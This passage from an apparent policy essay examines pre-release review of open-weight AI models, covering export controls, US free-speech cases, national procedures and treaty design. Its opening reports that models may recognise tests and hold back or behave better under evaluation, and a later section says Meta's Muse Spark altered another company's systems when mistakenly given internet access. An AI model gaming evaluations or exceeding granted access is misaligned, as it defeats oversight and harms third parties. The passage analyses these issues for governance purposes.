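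The framework warns that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could appear weaker or better behaved in the review than it would be after release. A reviewer with full access to the weights can train the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. Reviewers can also read the model's written reasoning, if it has any, for signs that it has recognised the test. The framework asks developers to disclose whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final answers. These checks might reveal that a model is holding back, but a clean result would not rule it out.

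### Reviews and the pace of competition

A thorough review takes time that competitors may not spend. METR's suggestions for gpt-oss had to fit into 14 business days, and the GLM-5.3 delay lasted about as long. Moonshot AI replaced Kimi K3 after about three months. If a review took that long, the developer would often have a better model ready before the reviewer finished the old one.

Developers also disagree about what is safe to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning could still be right. Özcan and colleagues had noted a year earlier that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing,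 a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A company that delays release to test its model loses customers, and the delay may prevent little harm if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. A treaty could remove much of the pressure to release early by making every developer in its member states wait for the same review. It could not make developers in other countries wait, and their advantage would grow with the length of the review.

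### Sharing tests across borders

Under a treaty, reviewers in one country would need to test models from another, and export rules could hinder this, most clearly when the weights are unreleased. If the treaty listed those weights and kept the public-domain exemption, sending them to a foreign reviewer would still be a private transfer that needed a licence.

The test questions could also count as controlled technology. Most of the questions that OpenAI used for gpt-oss were harmless stand-ins, such as spotting errors in ordinary laboratory procedures, and probably do not count. More realistic tests might include controlled details of pathogens or weapons. Publishing the questions would exempt them in most cases, but it would also reveal those details and let developers train their models on the answers. A model's answers can be controlled too.

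Z.ai faces a further obstacle because the US Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu AI, on its Entity List in January 2025. An American laboratory would probably need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished set of hacking tests, even if the tests contained nothing that the rules restrict for other Chinese companies. American reviewers can more easily test a Chinese model themselves, because they don't have to send its developer anything. They can reach a verdict this way, but the developer can't rerun the tests to check it or to see whether its repairs have worked.

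As written, these rules could hinder testing, but that doesn't show that they often do in practice. A treaty could deal with the problem by exempting transfers of weights, tests and results between developers and approved reviewers, and by setting security standards for everyone who holds them. Without those standards, the exemption would create a risk, because each reviewer would hold another copy of an unreleased model that somebody could steal.

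## Earlier reviews of publications, and the free-speech limits on them

A bad test result keeps weights off the internet only if the developer agrees to withhold them or a government can force it to. Governments have previously used both voluntary agreements and compulsion to try to restrict the publication of dangerous knowledge. In the United States, compulsion is limited by the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech.

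### The hydrogen-bomb article

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. But the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear-weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, and when the magazine refused, it asked a court to stop publication.

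A court order of this kind is a prior restraint, which means it blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

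In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the magazine argued that everything in Morland's article was already public. The government replied that public facts can become restricted again when combined. Judge Warren did not need to accept the government's argument, because he found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that anyone could use it to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding dead ends. He granted the order because of what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

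The order bound only the magazine and the people working with it. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded that June, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published an article on the same subject. The order barred Knoll from saying whether that article was accurate. According to one statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up eleven lines of Morland's manuscript. In September, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

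An idea that fits in eleven lines is very hard to keep secret. Nobody could reconstruct Kimi K3's weights from a week of research in a library, so an order against the only company holding a set of weights would keep them secret for longer. But the government could again make its argument about assembling public facts. A model trained entirely on published biology papers contains no secrets, but it might combine those papers in a way no reader had.

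### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might violate the arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. MIT had been offering free copies of a paper on RSA, an encryption method later used across the internet. It withheld the copies for months while its lawyers considered the problem.

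The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to review cryptography papers. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise, and in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send drafts to the NSA, which would request any changes it wanted and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors would keep the final say. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and lifted it after protests.

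Some researchers sent in their papers, and the NSA asked for few changes. The arrangement put little burden on authors and gave the agency early notice of new work. But the agency couldn't stop an author who disagreed from publishing, and sometimes a paper became public even when its author cooperated. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

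Secrecy also depended on nobody else having the same idea. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, devised essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, and the three inventors at MIT found it independently four years later.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked both teams, and the journals *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

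The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals waited while officials tried, without success, to find a way of sending the full details only to scientists who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, and in March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

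The Dutch government did have legal power. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal would be an export of controlled technology under EU law. He applied under protest for a licence in April 2012 and received it the same month. His employer, Erasmus MC, then challenged the requirement in court.

In September 2013, a court in Haarlem sided with the government. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the judges thought Fouchier's work had too practical an aim to count as basic research. They also thought that using published methods did not put his new result in the public domain. In July 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether it was right, because Fouchier had got his licence and the court saw nothing left to contest. Whether a European scientist needs permission to publish such a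 paper therefore remains open, and a developer of weights could not safely rely on either answer.

### Encryption code and the Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, by two votes to one.

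Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, details the appeals judges' reasoning. They held that cryptographers use source code, which people can read, to express ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The judges answered that source code is also written for people to study, so a working program can still be speech.

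Once the judges had decided that the code was speech, the licensing system was hard to defend. Requiring a licence to speak is a prior restraint, and since 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system of film censorship, judges have demanded safeguards against officials who delay or decide arbitrarily. The encryption rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

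The ruling never became binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, telling Bernstein in effect that he could return to court if the government ever threatened him. Other courts have still used the ruling's reasoning. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment covers encryption source code.

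The encryption rules also treated print and files differently. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exploited this by printing its source code as a book, shipping the book to Europe and scanning it there. Doing the same with a large model's weights would be impractical, since Kimi K3 would fill about 2.8 billion pages at a thousand weights per page.

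### What made review work

The successful reviews involved a few known people who had reasons to cooperate. Fouchier and Kawaoka both had American government funding, and many cryptographers wanted to stay on good terms with the NSA. A few companies train most of the leading models, so a reviewer of weights would also know whom to ask. But Moonshot AI has no such reason to cooperate with an American agency, and neither does an employee who thinks all weights should be public.

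A developer also has a compromise that the advisory board lacked. The board wanted to publish the bird-flu results without the method, but had no safe way to get the method to those who needed it. A developer can publish a paper about its model, sell access through its own servers and let vetted researchers examine the weights under supervision. Withholding the weights therefore hinders science less than withholding a method does, though it still hinders it somewhat, because independent researchers lose the chance to study the model's inner workings.

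Parallel discovery is the bigger threat. Two teams altered the same virus within months of each other, and any of several developers may soon match a model that another one withholds. Delay can still be useful. Warren accepted that more countries would probably get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but still thought it was worth delaying. For weights, the delay is four to seven months according to several measurements. That might be enough time for software companies to fix the worst flaws a model can find, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

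### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that *Bernstein* does not help a developer who wants to publish weights. People write source code partly to communicate with other people, but nobody writes weights, and even an expert learns almost nothing from reading them without running the model or analysing it with other software. Weights mainly tell a machine what to do, like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer makes from source code.

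Researchers do learn from weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this isn't enough to make weights speech. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works, but the padlock still isn't speech. If it were, anything would count as speech about itself.

He allows two exceptions. If somebody posted weights as a protest against regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. People may also have a right to use a model, much as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. In 2024 he thought the second exception mattered little, because most people used closed models or reached open ones through the cloud. It matters more now that open-weight models are surging in popularity, as *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*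 (Vagle, 2026) describes. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may also need the weights themselves.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree that distributing weights is conduct, even if people have a right to receive a model's output. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights. They slightly overstate *Bernstein*, treating the Ninth Circuit as having ruled that object code is not speech. The court expressly left that question open.

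In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards algorithms as instructions, which governments may regulate fairly freely, and weights as data that represent an enormous body of human writing. People choose what goes into that body and how much each part counts. He points out that a language model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when a company uses algorithms to curate it.

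Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read weights. He notes that nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and that a law about music has to satisfy the First Amendment even though a melody has no literal meaning. He limits the argument to language models, excluding models that play Go or predict how proteins fold, for example.

The CD comparison seems weaker than the argument about curation. A CD player plays back a recorded song, whereas a model produces text that nobody put into it. Paradis concedes the difference but replies that no Supreme Court decision makes it decisive, which is true. But the argument about curation doesn't fit every dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 got better at hacking mainly through practice on programming and security tasks after pretraining, and choosing those tasks looks more like building a tool than editing an anthology.

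Judges could also approach the question by considering whether a model's output is protected speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that a chatbot's words are protected. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept that view in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if TechFreedom is right, protection for the answers would not automatically extend to the weights that produce them, just as freedom of the press doesn't give everyone a right to export printing machinery.

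The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. Lower courts that accepted a program as speech have often still let the government regulate what it does. In 2001, an appeals court held that the First Amendment applied to DeCSS, a DVD-copying program, but upheld an order against it as a content-neutral rule that affected speech only incidentally.

The closest case to a release of weights may be Defense Distributed's. The company wanted to post files for 3D-printed guns online, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to let it do so while its lawsuit continued. The majority reasoned that if the company later won, it would have suffered only a delay, but if it posted the files and later lost, they would stay online for ever. This is the disparity of risk that Warren described, and it applies fully to weights. However, the case was settled, so the courts never decided whether the files were speech.

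### How strictly a court would judge a release rule

If weights are not speech, a rule on releasing them needs little more than a rational purpose and a law authorising it. If they are speech, whether the rule is upheld depends largely on how a court classifies it.

A content-based rule singles out speech for what it communicates. It must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than that interest requires. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs only an important interest and does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

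A list that defines controlled weights by training compute is easier to defend as content-neutral, because the threshold doesn't depend on what a model can say. A test of whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen is a better guide to danger, but Mark and Scher think a court might well call it content-based, because the reviewers would be judging text about a particular subject.

Mark and Scher still think such a test could survive. Their main precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from giving even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups, without having to prove that an attack was coming. They argue that a dangerous open model would likewise give terrorists resources they lack. The comparison supports the government's interest but fits the act of publishing less well. The Court stressed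 that the law covered only help given to, or coordinated with, specific foreign groups and left people free to speak independently, and a developer that posts weights for everyone isn't coordinating with anyone.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and sees only a narrow path left for federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings. Part of the difficulty is unrelated to speech, since courts now expect Congress to authorise major new policies clearly. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need a new statute before it could license models.

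*The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026) predicts that officials will work around or ignore court rulings on AI that they find unacceptable. They might in an emergency, but in the encryption dispute the government changed its rules while the case was still going on.

### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume strong protection from the start. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) includes a caution that its analysis is a starting point and outside the expertise of MIRI, which supervised the work and employs Scher.

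Their advice makes sense mainly because, if a court struck down a licensing law, developers who were waiting for permission could publish all their weights the next day, and a better law a year later could not get those weights back. Including deadlines and appeals makes that outcome less likely and is a small burden by comparison.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require when a licensing system restricts speech because of its content:

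- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A content-neutral system can do without some of these, but it still needs clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal.

The Supreme Court gave an idea of what "prompt" means in 1971, when it allowed customs officers to keep seizing obscene imports only if the government went to court within 14 days and the court finished within 60 more. If judges applied the same limits to weights, a contested release could take 74 days. A developer that replaces its model every three months could tolerate that delay, but 14 days is very little time for a reviewer who has to retrain a model to find out what it could be made to do.

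Deadlines also change what happens when an agency does nothing. Treating silence as approval is too risky for a release, but treating it as refusal lets officials block a publication forever without giving a reason, which the safeguards are meant to prevent. The best compromise is probably to make the agency ask a judge for a temporary order before the deadline. The judge could then do as Warren did and weigh an error that a court can correct against one that it can't.

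The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with safety review. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before release, as drug companies do, yet their fourth safeguard requires the government to justify a refusal. Existing tests can't show that a model is safe, so if the developer has to prove safety, an honest reviewer might never approve a very capable model. If the government has to prove danger instead, developers can release models that nobody has tested thoroughly. A statute could split the burden by requiring the developer to submit the weights and complete specified tests, after which the government would have to prove that the results exceed a stated threshold.

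American export control would be a poor way to restrict the publication of weights. The 2018 statute behind the controls exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by a letter that takes effect immediately. It used that power in June 2026 against Anthropic's closed models, which Lawfare describes as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A similar letter forbidding a developer to publish would invite the objections raised in Bernstein. The exemption for published information has so far prevented that conflict. A Harvard Law Review essay treats the exemption as a way to build First Amendment values into the export rules, so a government that removed it for weights would probably have to defend the change in court.

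### Can a treaty override the First Amendment?

In American law, a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protection of free speech. A treaty can sometimes let Congress legislate on matters otherwise outside its power, as the Supreme Court held in 1920 in a case about migratory birds. But according to the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

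The Court applied this to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A law in Washington, D.C., banned signs critical of a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy, and officials defended it partly by citing the country's duty under international law to protect the dignity of embassies. The Court struck down the ban on signs. So if weights are speech, a law that carries out a treaty on weights has to pass the same free-speech tests as any other law.

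A treaty could still help the government defend a publication restriction in court. A court may doubt that silencing one American developer achieves anything when a Chinese company is about to publish an equivalent model. If China had accepted the same rule, the restriction would be much more likely to work, and the government could more easily show that it was necessary.

American negotiators could also ask for a clause that makes each state's duties subject to its constitution. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause for surprise inspections, which lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. Without such a clause, an American court ruling could put the United States in breach, because international law does not accept a country's constitution as an excuse. But other members would worry that the clause let the United States promise less than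 they had. They might reasonably ask it to pass the law, and perhaps defend it in court, before their own duties began.

### The same question in Europe

European courts focus less on whether something is speech than on whether a restriction is proportionate. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member, protects the freedom to impart information but allows limits that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security, public safety or health. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that scientific research shall be "free of constraint", but it also allows proportionate limits. No European court has decided whether these rights cover weights. A developer could reasonably argue that they do, but a government could more easily justify requiring a licence than it could in the United States.

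Prior restraints are lawful under the convention if judges examine them with great care. The European Court of Human Rights set out this approach in 1991 in a case about *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. British courts had barred newspapers from printing the book's allegations. The European court accepted the ban until July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but found that keeping it in force afterwards violated the newspapers' rights because the contents were no longer secret.

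The *Spycatcher* ruling supports a treaty requiring a licence before weights are released, but makes a ban on reposting them afterwards harder to defend. The comparison is imperfect because the British government mainly wanted to protect a secret, which is impossible once people have read it. A ban on hosting a dangerous model could still make the model harder to get, but a government would need evidence that the ban reduced harm.

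EU courts don't let treaties override fundamental rights either. The *Kadi* case of 2008 concerned an EU measure that froze a man's assets to carry out a UN Security Council decision. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure because he had had no proper chance to defend himself. The EU can also ask the court to examine a draft treaty before joining it. In 2017, the court found that a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data breached the Charter, and the two sides had to renegotiate. US federal courts don't give such advance opinions, so the United States would find out whether its release rule was constitutional only after someone challenged it.

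## Who reviews releases today, and what an international review would need

As of December 2026, the United States, China and the European Union all have some procedure for examining advanced models. None requires an independent test of dangerous abilities before a developer publishes weights, and each treats open-weight models differently.

### The United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

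The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the start of July, was in effect a review of the models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, then acted after Amazon apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order the worst version of a licensing regime because it came after release and followed no agreed test or threshold.

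The voluntary framework seems to exclude open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models published by American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion also covers Chinese open models. The Information reported in November that the administration still refused to release details, so outsiders can't check whether MacCarthy is right.

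The government's export rules exempt published weights, so its best chance to examine an American open model is before the weights are published. If the reports are accurate, it has given up that chance. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 only after their developers had announced them.

Six companies made further commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

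These commitments cover how a company runs itself. An auditor could ask how Meta or Nvidia decides whether to publish weights, and a good standard would require a record of that decision, but nothing in the announced deadlines gives the auditor a say in the decision. The accord also leaves out Thinking Machines and Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in early December.

### China

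China's internet regulator reviews AI services under rules from 2023. These rules do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the Chinese public, so uploading weights does not by itself trigger a review.

A second procedure began on 16 October 2026. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 23.

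A state-linked account summarised the thresholds for large models as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classifies as "core data", such as data vital to national security.

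China's export controls treat open weights leniently. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) explains that models already published stay outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit but is exempt because it came out in July. Moonshot AI would presumably have had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built on K3 and published on 4 November.

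China's commerce ministry explained its reasons in a question-and-answer session, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It wants to stop "non-state actors" from getting tools that write and mutate malware, so it would ban exports of those tools. It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. But it also wants to encourage open source, and describes the automatic licence as more or less "report and export".

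GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that can build complete cyberattacks, shows how these aims could conflict. If such a model counts as malware technology, the developer is not allowed to export it. If it counts only as a tool for finding flaws, the developer can publish it as soon as it files the form. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is covered.

For a developer wanting to publish, the draft therefore works much like the American encryption rule after 2000, which required notice but not permission. The registration form asks for details of the recipient, which suits a sale to one customer better than a download page. The state-linked account announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release open models. Such fast clearance suggests that officials did little testing of their own.

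CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what the draft could mean for the AI sovereignty of other countries. In its October form, the draft would let developers continue to publish nearly everything. But it would give the ministry a register of large releases and a licence that the ministry could later stop granting automatically. Countries that rely on Chinese models would have no say in that decision.

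Chinese policy was already ambiguous before October. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness". The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi also called in the same speech for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped all three.

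Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the government already controls online life in China so tightly, but thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might. The October draft's bans on malware technology fit that prediction fairly well.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected China to settle on three levels: free release for basic models, a security review for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. They see China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power and a way to exploit the lack of American legal tools against published weights. The draft has something like the first and third levels. It includes the paperwork for the second, but so far no security test that a developer must pass before publishing.

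### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to treating open and closed models alike. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer of such a model must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

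The developer does this assessment itself and needs no approval before release. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice are also expected to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, declined to sign the code in 2025.

The threshold also misses some important models. Training DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, about half the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would usually have to notice the model first. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market, but withdrawing an open model would remove only the official download.

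| Procedure | Which models | Who examines them | Treatment of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US voluntary framework | The most capable; details unpublished | The government, if the developer agrees | Reportedly exempt |
| US accord | None in particular; it covers six companies | Auditors hired by the companies | Covered, at most, through audits of internal controls |
| China's rules on services | Those offered to the Chinese public | The internet regulator | Not covered until someone offers a service |
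| China's draft export list | Above 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters, or in the global top ten | The commerce ministry | Automatic licence; past releases exempt |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Covered |

### The case for exempting open weights

People who want to exempt open weights base their case mainly on competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet and many military systems. It argues that sharing software cut costs and gave generations of engineers a common foundation to build on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure, and that rules penalising them would favour the companies selling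 closed models.

Another fear is that restricting American releases would let Chinese models dominate. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. It argues that such restrictions would probably not slow China down. Universities, start-ups and most governments can't afford to train a leading model, so they would build on Chinese ones instead, and China would gain influence over standards and security.

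For countries without a leading developer, the argument is about autonomy. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and promoted it as a model any company could download and run across borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls.

But a free download doesn't guarantee independence. Another article in Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to Ethiopia two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. Unlike with telecoms equipment, a country can keep running its copy of the weights whatever the supplier does, but it would still depend on the supplier for the next model.

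### The case for including them

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but thinks the industry campaign went too far in winning an exemption from safety review. Meta's Muse Spark is the best example in support of this view. During a security test of version 1.1, a closed model, an outside tester mistakenly gave it internet access, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the new version less just because more people will be able to run it.

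Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards on closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, but this seems weak, since the provider of a closed model can watch for that and stop it.

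Özcan and colleagues argue that demonstrated safety should determine how open a release is, rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Their tiers would allow most models to be released freely and restrict only those that a risk assessment found too dangerous. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a similar rule, but with the aim of increasing American releases. Laboratories that wanted antitrust protection to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

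Most arguments for an exemption are arguments against a ban, and a two-week test of a few very large models would not give Chinese developers global dominance. These arguments are stronger against a slow or expensive review. A start-up may struggle to pay for weeks of testing, or to wait while a rival publishes, and an established company selling closed models would have a motive to lobby for tougher tests. A review that never blocked a release would avoid these problems but be of little use. MacCarthy accepts that a review needs a ban on models that fail.

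### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents that month, and that they have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions. It mentions no commitment on open weights. Either government could still use the channel to warn the other, for example, that a newly published model was helping people attack power stations.

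Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, published the day the summit opened, that the United States would be a more credible negotiator if it had leading open models. Each side would then be accepting limits on its own developers. Otherwise, China might see a US proposal on open weights as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Hedlin also suggested sharing methods for safer open models with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

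MacCarthy would put pressure on China by admitting only reviewed models, open or closed, to the American market. The United States would lose that leverage if it exempted open models. The two proposals are compatible, because the United States could subsidise its own open models and require all of them to pass a review.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not mention the publication of weights, but negotiators could define "independent checks" to include a review before release.

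### One reviewer or many

A treaty could provide some assurance that a model held back in one country won't be released in another a week later, which no national review can do. It could do this by creating an international reviewer or by having states recognise one another's reviews.

An international reviewer would apply one standard to every model. But it would need access to unreleased weights from American and Chinese companies, and each government would worry that the other had agents on the staff. The reviewer would also be slow to set up, and a backlog would delay every developer.

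Mutual recognition would be quicker, because some of the reviewers already exist. The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, the month it came out. Civil aviation has used a similar system since the 1940s. Under the Chicago Convention, each state accepts another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy, provided the issuing state's standards meet an agreed minimum.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's review. American regulators certified the aircraft in 2017, and others largely accepted their work. After two crashes, China grounded it two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before it flew again. The system recovered because regulators could ground the planes. If a reviewer wrongly cleared a set of weights, the other members could stop trusting that reviewer, but they could not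 recall the published weights.

Recognition also gives developers a reason to look for the easiest reviewer. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 5 per cent chance, independently, of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that could try all five would have a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one clearance (1 − 0.95⁵). If two assigned reviewers both had to agree, the chance would be 0.25 per cent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since reviewers use similar tests and tend to miss the same things.

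A second reviewer also makes wrongful refusals more common. If each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a safe model, at least one would refuse it 19 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for the few models near the top of the range, since a refusal can be reversed, but requiring two reviewers would be a poor rule for ordinary models.

The best arrangement is probably to have a home reviewer for every model above the trigger, and a second reviewer from another member state for the most capable ones. The international body would then only need to set the minimum tests, assign the second reviewer and settle disputes. The United States and China would each have to let the other's experts test some of its companies' models, which neither has agreed to do.

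### A trigger that everyone can verify

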